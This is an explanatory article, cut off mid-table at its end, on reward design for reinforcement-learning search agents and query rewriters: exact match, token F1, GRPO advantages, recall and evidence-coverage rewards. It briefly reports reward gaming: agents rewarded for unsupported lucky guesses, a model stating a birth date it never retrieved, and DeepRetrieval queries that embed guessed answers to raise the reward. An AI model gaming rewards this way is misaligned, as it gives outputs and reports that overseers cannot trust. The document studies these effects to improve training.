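# Retrieval, evidence-coverage and rubric rewards for search and deep-research agents

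## How search agents are trained and what their rewards see

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, issuing search queries and reading the results before it answers. In plain retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), by contrast, the software typically fetches documents once, using the user's question as the query, and the model answers from the results. One fetch is often not enough. For example, finding the birthplace of a product's creator requires first finding out who the creator is. A deep-research agent is a search agent that works through many sources and usually writes a long report with citations.

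Early search agents mostly followed hand-written prompts or imitated recorded examples of good searching, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning needs no such examples. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Partial credit is any reward for something other than a correct final answer, whether or not the agent also gets the answer right. Whether partial credit helps depends a good deal on what the agent already learns from the outcome reward and what that reward misses.

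### A question followed through to its answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes several complete rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a question, including the reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer. One of the questions asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. This is a two-hop question because the answer depends on two linked facts.

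The model first reasons that it has to identify the singer, so it searches for the fragrance. The top passage shows that Curious is a Britney Spears perfume. The model needs that name for its next query, a search for Spears's birthplace, which returns a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. It then searches for McComb itself, which Jin and colleagues interpret as self-checking, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". A comparison model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

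The model is prompted to put its queries and answers between special markers. When it closes a query, the software pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine, pastes the top three passages into the text and resumes generation. If the model has written neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence prompting it to rethink. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a fixed limit on actions. In this setup, the search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web.

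A search agent's rollout mixes text the model wrote with text it retrieved. Search-R1 masks the retrieved text, so the loss that training minimises covers only the model's own tokens. Without the mask, training would also push the model to reproduce the retrieved passages. Masking raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.343 to 0.431 and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.262 to 0.303, although the smaller model did slightly better without it on two of the seven test sets. With masking, a retrieval reward can affect the model only through the reasoning and queries that led to a document.

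### Where the questions come from

Most of the training questions come from a few multi-hop datasets. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia, with the sentences needed to answer each one marked. Each question comes with two gold paragraphs (*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026); a gold document is one that a dataset's annotators or generator marked as needed. 2WikiMultiHopQA, introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), uses templates and the Wikidata database to generate questions together with their reasoning paths. The supporting facts for each question lie in two to four paragraphs (*Locate Then Ask*, 2022). MuSiQue has questions of two to four hops, and Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small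 Search Agents*, call it the hardest multi-hop dataset in the evaluations of the papers they build on.

Two other kinds of test are closer to actual research. OpenAI's BrowseComp consists of short-answer questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check, and developers now generate similar synthetic questions for training. In report benchmarks such as DeepResearch Bench, the agent writes a long document, and a judge model (a language model used as a grader) scores it against a set of criteria.

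### Scoring the final answer

Search-R1 uses exact match (EM). A program normalises the model's answer and the reference answer, which typically means removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and gives 1 if the two strings are then equal and 0 otherwise. The full reward is just

r = EM(model's answer, reference answer).

Jin and colleagues added no bonus for correct formatting and trained no neural reward model.

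Token F1 is more lenient. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). For the perfume question, the answer "McComb" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67,

where exact match gives 0. Unfortunately "Houston, Mississippi" earns 0.5, for naming the right state next to the wrong town. F1 measures overlap in wording, and overlap in wording is only loosely related to being nearly right.

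Exact match and F1 can also give a good answer no credit. Another Search-R1 question asks for the title of Weezer's debut album, and the reference answer is "The Blue Album". The model found a passage calling the album self-titled and often known as "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer", which scores 0 on both measures. Jin and colleagues list this as a failure and blame misleading passages, but a self-titled album by Weezer is called *Weezer*. A judge model, which compares meanings, might well accept the answer, but it requires an extra model call per rollout and can make its own mistakes.

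### From rewards to advantages

A reward has to become an instruction to the training algorithm, to make this rollout more likely or less. Search-R1's default algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, drops that network. It samples several rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

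Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With outcome rewards, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. With masking, only the tokens the model wrote receive it. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If one of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If two of the four are correct, each correct rollout gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1.

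Now suppose all four rollouts on the perfume question go wrong, each in its own way:

| Rollout | Needed articles found | Final answer | Exact match | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none, did not search | Houston, Texas | 0 | 0 |
| B | none, poor query | New York City, New York | 0 | 0 |
| C | the perfume | Los Angeles, California | 0 | 0 |
| D | the perfume and Britney Spears | Kentwood, Louisiana | 0 | 0 |

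Rollout D found both articles but then picked the town where Spears grew up instead of the one where she was born. It still gets a reward of 0, like every other rollout in the group, so the mean and every deviation from it are 0. (The formula alone would give 0/0, but implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0.) The group contributes nothing to the update apart from any separate penalty for drifting from the starting model. Token F1 would also give every rollout 0, since no answer shares a word with the reference.

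This is the problem of sparse reward, and it is normal for a weak model. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue with five rollouts per question. Early in training, a little under 5% of its answers matched exactly. If all questions were equally hard, all five rollouts would miss about 79% of the time (0.954⁵). The true share must be higher, because failures are concentrated on the hard questions. Even when the training runs peaked at 20 to 22% exact matches, the same calculation gives about 31%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe, discards groups in which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong and samples others instead. This saves computation, but it also discards anything the model could have learned from rollout D.

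Jayadas and colleagues also tested whether a denser reward helps. They compared exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for wrong but well-formatted answers, using three random seeds each. At the longest training length that all nine runs shared, exact match came last for every seed. Its average score on seven test sets, measured by exact match, was 0.271, against 0.305 for F1, 0.307 for F1 with the floor, and 0.092 for the untrained model. They hypothesize, as above, that too many groups had identical rewards, but they did not log the spread within groups. Part of the gap came from rollouts that never finished, which made up 22.8% of rollouts on the multi-hop sets under exact match and 12.7% under F1. They also discuss an earlier study, on models of 3 billion parameters and more, in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving final answers.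 So it seems plausible that denser rewards help very small models, but whether they help larger ones is unsettled.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The outcome reward also reinforces correct guesses. If rollout A had guessed "McComb, Mississippi" without searching, every token would have received an advantage of +1.73, including any reasoning that led it not to search. The only correct rollout in a group gets the largest possible advantage, which is the square root of G − 1 for a group of G rollouts: 1.73 for four, 2 for five, and 7.9 for the 64 that DeepSeekMath sampled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One lucky guess on a hard question therefore changes the model more than one of several sound solutions to an easier question.

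Some HotpotQA questions ask for a comparison between two names, so a random guess is right half the time. In one Search-R1 example, the question is whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. The model found that Henry was born in 1949, but its search for Hoyer's birth year returned a passage it had already seen, with no birth date in the part that Jin and colleagues print. The model stated an exact birth date for Hoyer anyway and answered correctly. The answer was hardly a blind guess, since the passage says Hoyer played college summer baseball in 1995. But the birth date did not come from the search results, and the exact-match reward gave the answer full credit.

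A single advantage covers the whole rollout, so good search steps are penalised when the answer is bad. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated how often this happens. They counted a penalised search step as probably correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in a successful rollout on the same question. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 43.97% of the penalised steps were probably correct. The test is rough (the researchers read 100 such steps and found 89% helpful), and it can't identify any correct steps in a group like A to D, where no rollout succeeded. Still, the penalties seem to hurt performance. Average F1 rose from 52.63 to 56.25 when Wu and colleagues shrank them in proportion to the share of a step's documents that also appeared in a successful rollout, with the rest of the set-up unchanged.

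### What outcome-only training achieves

From all this one might expect training on final answers alone to go badly. It went rather well, which is why Search-R1 became the baseline that later reward designs have to beat. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop questions, and measured exact match on seven datasets. For the 7-billion model:

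| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, one fetch | 0.299 | 0.235 | 0.058 | 0.304 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 0.242 | 0.273 | 0.083 | 0.276 |
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.431 |

The model also searched more often as training went on, though the reward had no term for searching. These figures are for PPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs, and the same model averaged only 0.350 with GRPO. A companion study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), tried adding a retrieval reward and suggests that the outcome reward may be enough, because a search that finds the right text tends to lead to the right answer.

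That argument holds when the model sometimes succeeds. It is weaker for MuSiQue, where the trained model still misses four in five questions, and even weaker for questions that need a dozen searches. It doesn't apply to long reports, which have no single answer string to match.

### Where partial credit can attach

Partial credit restores a signal to groups like A to D, and GRPO makes that signal surprisingly strong. If rollout D gets a bonus of 0.1 for its two documents, the rewards become 0, 0, 0, 0.1. D's advantage is then +1.73, the same as if it alone had answered correctly, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. Had rollout A been correct, the bonus would only have reduced D's penalty from −0.58 to −0.42. When all the rollouts fail, a small bonus therefore determines the advantages, whether or not it rewards something useful. The 0.1 floor in the experiment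 by Jayadas and colleagues is a mild example. In their longest runs, it produced the highest peak training reward of the three designs but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training, because it rewarded well-formatted wrong answers.

A designer can add such a bonus to the rollout's total reward, as here, or credit it to particular steps. DeepSeekMath describes a form of step-level credit for mathematics, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow.

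A reward can depend on the documents the agent retrieved, the facts it established along the way, or, for long reports, what the final text states. To score retrieval, a program compares the documents with the gold list, so D gets a hit reward and A gets nothing. The fact to establish here is that Curious is a Britney Spears perfume, which an agent might retrieve and overlook, or know without retrieving. To score a long report, a judge model checks the text for required facts or against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for that one question.

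## Document recall as a reward for rewriting queries

Rewards for retrieving documents are older than search agents. From 2017 on, researchers trained small models that only rewrote queries before a search engine ran them. The reward depended on the documents the search returned, not on answers produced from them.

Rewriting a query helps because many search engines match words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight, so it can miss a relevant document that uses different words. In *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, Nogueira (2019) reports that on three datasets, BM25's top 1,000 results contained a correct document for only 30 to 60% of the queries. He also cites a question-answering system whose F1 was 78% when it received the right document and 30% when it had to find the document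 itself.

### Recall at K

Recall at K is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first K results:

R@K = (relevant documents in the top K) / (all relevant documents).

Suppose a query has four relevant documents, and the search engine ranks three of them at positions 2, 5 and 30 and misses the fourth. Then R@3 is 1/4, R@10 is 2/4 and R@40 is 3/4. A rewrite that also brings in the fourth document at position 38 raises R@40 to 1 and leaves R@10 at 2/4. Calculating recall requires a list of relevant documents for every training query, and retrieving a relevant document that is missing from the list adds nothing to the reward.

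### Choosing words for a new query

Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, used R@40 as the only reward. Their system first runs the original query and collects candidate words from the results. At test time, the candidates are the words of the query plus the first 300 words of each of the top seven Wikipedia articles. A neural network reads the query and each candidate in its context, and outputs the probability that the candidate belongs in the new query. During training, the system includes each word at random with that probability, so that it can learn from varied rewrites. At test time, it keeps every word whose probability exceeds a threshold. The search engine then runs the new query, and the system computes R@40.

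The training algorithm, REINFORCE, is an older relative of PPO and GRPO. For each rewrite it minimises

(R − R̄) × Σ −log P(t | q₀),

where the sum runs over the selected words t, q₀ is the original query, R is the recall achieved, and R̄ is a second network's estimate of the recall to expect. The difference R − R̄ serves as the advantage, and all the selected words receive it, including any that made no difference to the search. The trained model did select common words such as "the", and Nogueira and Cho put this down to a reward with no penalty for neutral terms.

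They used three datasets. In TREC-CAR, the query is the title of a Wikipedia article followed by a section title, such as "Sea Turtle, Diet", and the relevant documents are the paragraphs of that section (3.6 on average). In Jeopardy, the query is a clue from the quiz show, and the one relevant document is the Wikipedia article whose title is the answer. In the third, built from Microsoft Academic, the query is the title of a paper and the relevant documents are the papers it cites (17.9 on average). Recall at 40, in per cent, was as follows:

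| Method | TREC-CAR | Jeopardy | Microsoft Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Standard expansion, no training | 45.1 | 30.5 | 12.3 |
| Supervised network | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Estimated upper bound | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

Nogueira and Cho report a relative gain of 5–20% over strong baselines. The gain is only 6 to 8% over the strongest baseline, a network trained on labels to identify single words that improve a search. On Jeopardy, the gain over the original query is much larger, at 44%, but standard query expansion achieves about two-thirds of that gain without any training.

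To estimate the upper bound, the paper splits the test queries into small subsets (of 100, for example), trains a separate model on each until it overfits, and averages the rewards. It calls the estimate conservative because training may have missed better rewrites. But the estimate also seems generous, because each model was scored on the same queries it trained on and could memorise words that happen to work for one query but that no general rule would pick out. Part of the gap may therefore be impossible to close for any rewriter that hasn't seen the queries before.

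Rewriting the query more than once brought no significant improvement, which isn't surprising for tasks where one good query can fetch everything. This result would be a poor basis for predicting whether repeated rewriting helps with the perfume question, where the second query must include a name found in the first search.

### Ranking metrics, and a reward without searching

The follow-up was *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, by Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018). They trained ten rewriters, each on its own random tenth of the data, and an aggregator model to merge and re-rank their result lists. The rewriters could train in parallel, so training took one day instead of ten for the same amount of computation.

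They also tried rewards that depend on the order of the results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. Mean average precision (MAP) takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts a missed document as 0, and averages. R-Precision is the precision within the top R results, where R is the number of relevant documents. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each relevant document less credit the lower it stands, and divides the total by the best total possible. Take the list from before, with relevant documents at positions 2, 5 and 30, and a better one with them at 1, 2 and 3. Each misses the fourth document:

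| Metric | Relevant at 2, 5, 30 | Relevant at 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| R-Precision | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| NDCG@40 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The four order-sensitive rewards trained rewriters that did about as well as those trained with Recall@40, or slightly worse. A plausible reason is that a later component can reorder documents but can't recover one that was never retrieved. When Nogueira and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, as the aggregator, MAP on TREC-CAR rose from 14.3 to 36.4. With BERT in place, replacing the ten trained rewriters with the best non-neural expansion method lowered the score by just 0.9 points, so most of the quality of the final ranking came from BERT.

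Recall has a practical cost, because every training step requires a search. Nogueira and Cho's best model took 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. Wang, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval*, replaced the search with a query-performance predictor, a formula that estimates from word statistics alone how well a query will do. Their reward was

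r = λ × F1 + (1 − λ) × predictor score,

with λ = 0.5 by default. F1 measures word overlap with a known paraphrase, that is, another query that shares a relevant document. The best predictor favoured words that are frequent in the collection, but not too frequent.

Across 172 rewrites by other models, the predictor's scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the NDCG the rewrites achieved, which is a real but weak signal to optimise. The trained model turned "rsa definition key" into "what is the rsa of before", and 35 of its 43 test rewrites began with "what is". Wang and colleagues attribute these repeated openings to the lack of pretrained word representations. A version trained on F1 alone wrote similar nonsense. Adding the rewrites to the original queries changed NDCG@10 from 0.5462 to 0.5470, which is not a significant difference.

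### Language models as rewriters

These systems are history now. A language model can write any query instead of recombining retrieved words, and it starts out writing fluent ones. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO to reason about a request and then write a query. The reward was a retrieval metric plus a term for correct formatting. For literature search the metric was Recall@3,000, computed on results from the real search engines of PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov:

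| Query from | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| User, unchanged | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| Same model before training | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Best earlier system | 24.7% | 32.1% |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.1% | 63.2% |
| DeepRetrieval without reasoning | 51.9% | 53.3% |

The best earlier system was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reference queries from GPT-4o and human annotators. DeepRetrieval outperformed it by a very large margin, which suggests that the reference queries were far from the best ones for these search engines. The gain was also large because there was much room for improvement. With a dense retriever, which compares meanings instead of words and had already been trained on HotpotQA, DeepRetrieval raised NDCG@10 on that dataset only from 70.0 to 70.1.

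For question-answering datasets, Jiang and colleagues based the reward on the rank of the first passage that contains the answer. The model can therefore earn a higher reward by guessing the answer and putting it in the query. They estimate that 41.5% of the trained model's queries on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, contained answers supplied by the model, against 22.1% on Natural Questions and 4.6% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. When they removed these answers from the TriviaQA queries, most of the improvement disappeared. Searching for a suspected answer is often sensible, but a model that does this will also search for its wrong guesses, and the method helps little when the model has no plausible guess.

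*ConvSearch-R1* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to conversations, where a query such as "where was she born?" makes sense only after the earlier turns. The model rewrites the query to stand alone. Each turn has one gold passage, and the reward depends on that passage's rank, falling from 2 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 10 and 0 at rank 100. A malformed output incurs a penalty of 0.1.

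Zhu and colleagues chose this shape because the usual metrics gave too sparse a signal. Suppose four rewrites place the gold passage at ranks 15, 40, 80 and beyond 100. NDCG@3 is 0 for all of them, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from the group, as with the four wrong answers to the perfume question. The new reward, interpolated linearly between the points above, is 0.94, 0.67, 0.22 and 0. In their experiments it beat the other reward functions they tried. On TopiOCQA, a dataset of conversations that change topic, the trained 3-billion-parameter model with a dense retriever reached an MRR@3 (counting only the first three results) of 51.4, against 38.5 for the best earlier method, and a Recall@100 of 85.7, against 79.9.

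### Refining the queries of a finished agent

A rewriter can also revise a trained search agent's queries before they reach the web. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, built one because the agents' own queries were often bad. In 300 rollouts of the agent WebSailor on BrowseComp, a judge model found fault with 47% of the query batches, typically because the queries left out a known constraint, were too vague, or repeated one another. The agent answered correctly in 26.8% of the rollouts without a faulty batch (11 of 41) and 6.2% of the rest (16 of 259). This comparison can't show how many failures the queries caused, because harder questions need more searches and so offer more chances for a faulty batch.

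The refiner receives the question, the agent's latest reasoning and its planned queries, and writes a replacement batch. It first imitates rewrites by GPT-5.2 and then trains with PPO. Its reward counts entities instead of documents. For each search step, annotations list the entities that the agent should find. A query hits an entity if the name appears in at least 30% of the top ten snippets (so three of ten), and a batch hits it if any of its queries does. The program runs the old and new batches and scores each entity:

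| Original batch | Refined batch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| missed | hit | +1.0 |
| hit | hit | +0.1 |
| hit | missed | −0.8 |
| missed | missed | −0.2 |

The reward is the average over the entities, with a flat −1 for unusable output or for a negative average when at least half the queries return nothing. Suppose a step has three expected entities and the original batch hits only the first. A refined batch that hits the first two earns (0.1 + 1.0 − 0.2)/3 = 0.3. Returning the original queries unchanged earns (0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = −0.1. A batch that finds the second entity but loses the first earns (1.0 − 0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0, more than the unchanged queries, although both find one entity of three. The weights thus favour change somewhat more than plain recall would. The 30% threshold screens out stray mentions, but it also means that a query that finds the only page about an obscure person can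 count as a miss.

The refiner, together with a second model that filters the search results, raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 10.8% to 17.6% for WebSailor and from 39.9% to 45.6% for Tongyi DeepResearch, a stronger agent, without retraining either one. The entity reward accounts for a modest part of these gains, because the refiner trained only to imitate GPT-5.2 had already reached 15.6% and 44.4%.

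### Where recall fits, and what it leaves out

Recall is a suitable reward for a query rewriter when the ranked list is the final product. Someone searching PubMed for every trial of a drug expects to screen many documents and is hurt most by the relevant ones the search misses, so even Recall@3,000 is a reasonable measure. It makes almost no sense for a search agent that reads only the top three passages, because a relevant document at position 2,900 counts as much as one at position 1.

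Which rewriter performs better can depend on how many passages the system uses. On QReCC, another conversational dataset, Zhu and colleagues compared their model's rewrites with human ones, using BM25 for retrieval. The human rewrites brought the gold passage into the top 100 for 98.5% of queries, against 88.1% for the model's. But the model's rewrites had the higher MRR@3, at 56.5 against 39.8. They are therefore better for an agent that reads three passages, but worse for a system that re-ranks a hundred.

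Recall also ignores redundancy. If two relevant paragraphs state the same fact, both count, and a document with the one missing fact counts no more than either of them. Recall doesn't penalize irrelevant results either, though they take up space in an agent's context and can mislead it.

The QREF experiments give some idea of how much this matters. WebSailor scored 12.9% on BrowseComp with the refiner alone, 13.5% with the filter alone, and 17.6% with both. In one example, the question was which club a certain defender helped to coach in 2018. WebSailor's own queries returned mostly pages about Bristol City, and it answered "Bristol City". The refined queries retrieved the page about the right player, Djimi Traoré, but the agent gave the same wrong answer until the filter removed the distracting pages. A retrieval reward would have credited the refiner for that search whether or not the agent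 answered correctly.

The alternative is to reward the rewriter for the final answer, as Buck, Bulian and colleagues did in *Ask the Right Questions* (2018). According to Nogueira and colleagues, who built on this work, the rewriter produces twenty versions of a quiz question, a separate reading system answers from search snippets, and a selector picks one of the answers. The rewriter's reward is based on the reading system's answer, which Nogueira and colleagues score by token F1 in their own version. This reward needs a reference answer but no relevance labels. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, 2026) instead rewards a rewriter that searches several times solely for the ranking from its last query, so training needs labelled passages but no answers.

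An answer reward measures whether the reader can use the text, but it ties the rewriter to that particular reader. A good rewrite gets no reward if the reader picks out the wrong phrase. Buck and colleagues' system raised F1 from 34.6 to 45.6 with a weak reader on SearchQA, a set of Jeopardy! clues with snippets from Google. Nogueira and colleagues' version of the method, which used BERT as the reader, scored 69.1 both with and without rewriting. Some of the rewrites still led to better answers, since always picking the best candidate would have given 75.4, but the system could not identify those rewrites.

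## Credit for retrieving the gold documents

A query rewriter passes the documents it retrieves to another component, so its designer normally rewards either the documents or the answer. A search agent writes both the queries and the answer, so one reward can cover both. Experiments with this have had conflicting results. In a 2025 experiment, credit for retrieval changed average accuracy by at most 1.5 points in three settings and lowered it by almost 5 points in a fourth. In a 2026 experiment, agents whose reward was half retrieval beat agents with an outcome reward by 6 to 17 points. However, the term "retrieval reward" covers several quite different quantities, and the two experiments rewarded different ones.

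### What counts as a hit

The easiest test to set up is whether the reference answer appears in a retrieved passage, since this needs no annotated documents. In the perfume question from earlier, rollout D passes because the page on Britney Spears gives her birthplace. Rollout C found only the page on the perfume, which doesn't mention McComb, so it gets no credit. That page is a bridge document, meaning it lacks the answer but supplies the name the agent needs for its next query. String matching also produces false hits. A plain substring check finds the answer "no" inside "known", which is a problem for HotpotQA because it has yes-or-no questions. When the question is which of two men is older, any page that names the right man passes, even if it gives no birth date.

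Title matching compares the titles of the retrieved articles with the gold list, so the perfume page counts. It can also credit a passage that comes from the right article but lacks the needed sentence. But if one gold title is enough for the full bonus, C and D earn the same, and the second search earns no extra credit.

*Can David Beat Goliath?* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the StepSearch method (Zheng, An and colleagues, 2025) scores each search by lexical similarity, or how closely the wording of the results resembles the annotated evidence. Bridge documents earn credit this way, but so do wrong pages that share much of the right page's vocabulary, such as a page about a different singer's perfume.

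Recall credits each gold document separately. For a search agent it is computed not on one ranked list but on U, the set of all documents that the rollout retrieved in any of its searches. If S is the support set, meaning the gold documents for the question, then

recall = |U ∩ S| / |S|.

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) call this cumulative recall in *S3-R1*, and Han and colleagues, whose method is DAVID-GRPO, call it evidence coverage. The formula is the same, and both versions give partial credit to an agent that finds only some of the set, though the name "evidence coverage" may suggest otherwise.

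| Test | Rollout C (perfume page only) | Rollout D (both pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer string in a passage | 0 | 1 |
| At least one gold title | 1 | 1 |
| Lexical similarity | credit for one search | credit for two searches |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |

Because U is a set, each document counts once. Suppose the program instead added 0.5 every time a search returned a gold page. Rollout C could then repeat its first query and earn 1, as much as D earned for finding both pages. A designer who wants to credit individual searches can avoid this by giving each search only the increase it brings:

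credit for search t = recall after search t − recall before search t.

The increases add up to the final recall, so D's two searches earn 0.5 each and a repeated query earns 0.

Rewarding the F1 of the retrieved documents, which combines precision and recall, penalizes useless results but can discourage further searching. Suppose each search returns three passages and the first search has found one of two gold documents. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. If a second search finds the other document, F1 rises to 0.5, and if it finds nothing, F1 drops to 0.25. An agent maximizing F1 should therefore stop unless its next search has at least a 60% chance of finding the second document. Under recall alone, a failed search would leave the reward unchanged.

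Han and colleagues compared an F1-type reward with a recall reward on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. With the F1-type reward, the model searched less often (1.23 times per HotpotQA question, against 3.05 with recall) and retrieved the complete evidence for fewer questions (15.1%, against 31.6%). Its average exact match on six datasets was also lower, at 14.8% against 22.0%.

### Averaging recall with exact match

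Goel and colleagues combine the two goals in the simplest way:

R = (EM + recall) / 2.

Han and colleagues also give the answer and the documents equal weight. If rollout B in the perfume example had written a better query and found the perfume page, but all four answers were still wrong, GRPO would compute the advantages from rewards with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.177. The last column shows the advantages if the only partial credit were a bonus for retrieving the answer string.

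| Rollout | Recall | R | Advantage | Advantage with answer-string bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | +1.41 | +1.73 |

D scores highest under both kinds of retrieval credit, but the answer-string bonus penalises B and C as heavily as A, which never searched. If no rollout in the group had reached the Spears page, the bonus would have given the model no training signal, while recall would still have scored B and C above A.

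Suppose rollout A instead guesses "McComb, Mississippi" without searching. It earns (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as D, which has complete evidence and a wrong answer. The mean reward becomes 0.375 and every rollout is 0.125 away from it, so A and D get +1 and B and C get −1. The average makes lucky guesses less influential than exact match does, but it treats a wrong answer with full evidence as equal to a right answer with none. It also halves the reward for a correct answer that came from pages missing from the gold list.

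Like the 0.1 bonus earlier, the weight on recall matters only when some of the rollouts are right. When Han and colleagues set the weight on coverage to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, average exact match was 19.6%, 22.0% and 20.3%, respectively.

### Two experiments in conflict

The experiment from 2025 is in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, the companion to Search-R1. It used the answer-string test and a weight of 0.1. The reward also had a term for correct formatting, with a weight of 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion one, which gives these cases:

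| Answer | Format | Answer string retrieved | Reward, 3B | Reward, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | valid | yes or no | 1 | 1 |
| right | invalid | yes or no | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| wrong | valid | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| wrong | valid | no | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| wrong | invalid | not checked | 0 | 0 |

The baseline had the same formatting term, so the comparison isolates the 0.1 for retrieval. (The formatting term was itself a big help in some settings. It had raised the 3-billion model's average under PPO from 0.303 to 0.389.) The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Exact match without and with the retrieval reward was as follows:

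| Dataset | 3B, PPO | 3B, GRPO | 7B, PPO | 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.428 → 0.405 | 0.429 → 0.434 | 0.488 → 0.472 | 0.458 → 0.453 |
| TriviaQA | 0.607 → 0.567 | 0.602 → 0.605 | 0.644 → 0.629 | 0.632 → 0.628 |
| PopQA | 0.459 → 0.407 | 0.435 → 0.433 | 0.469 → 0.452 | 0.442 → 0.450 |
| HotpotQA | 0.371 → 0.326 | 0.372 → 0.379 | 0.436 → 0.436 | 0.412 → 0.416 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.387 → 0.330 | 0.383 → 0.378 | 0.412 → 0.402 | 0.404 → 0.375 |
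| MuSiQue | 0.150 → 0.104 | 0.148 → 0.142 | 0.187 → 0.180 | 0.180 → 0.164 |
| Bamboogle | 0.323 → 0.242 | 0.307 → 0.323 | 0.403 → 0.363 | 0.411 → 0.387 |
| Average | 0.389 → 0.340 | 0.382 → 0.385 | 0.434 → 0.419 | 0.420 → 0.410 |

Only one average rose, by 0.003. Scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, where an agent most needs several good searches, fell in all four settings. Giving the substring bonus a larger weight made the 7-billion-parameter model worse under PPO, though the training curves hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the outcome reward was enough and that the bonus may have steered the model away from searches it would otherwise have learned.

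This is good evidence against one particular reward. Finding the perfume page would have earned nothing. The bonus went only to rollouts that retrieved a passage containing the answer but still answered incorrectly, so a lucky guess still got the full 1, the same as a well-researched answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus reduced the difference in reward between reading such a passage correctly and misreading it from 0.6 to 0.5, which if anything slightly weakened the incentive to read correctly.

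Goel and colleagues rewarded recall in both correct and incorrect rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on MuSiQue only, allowing up to five BM25 searches that each returned five passages. They also generated extra training questions, but trained one version of the agent without them. The table gives exact match and recall for a single attempt, averaged over eight samples. CofCA is another multi-hop benchmark.

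| Dataset | Search-R1 | S3-R1, no synthetic questions | S3-R1, full |
|---|---|---|---|
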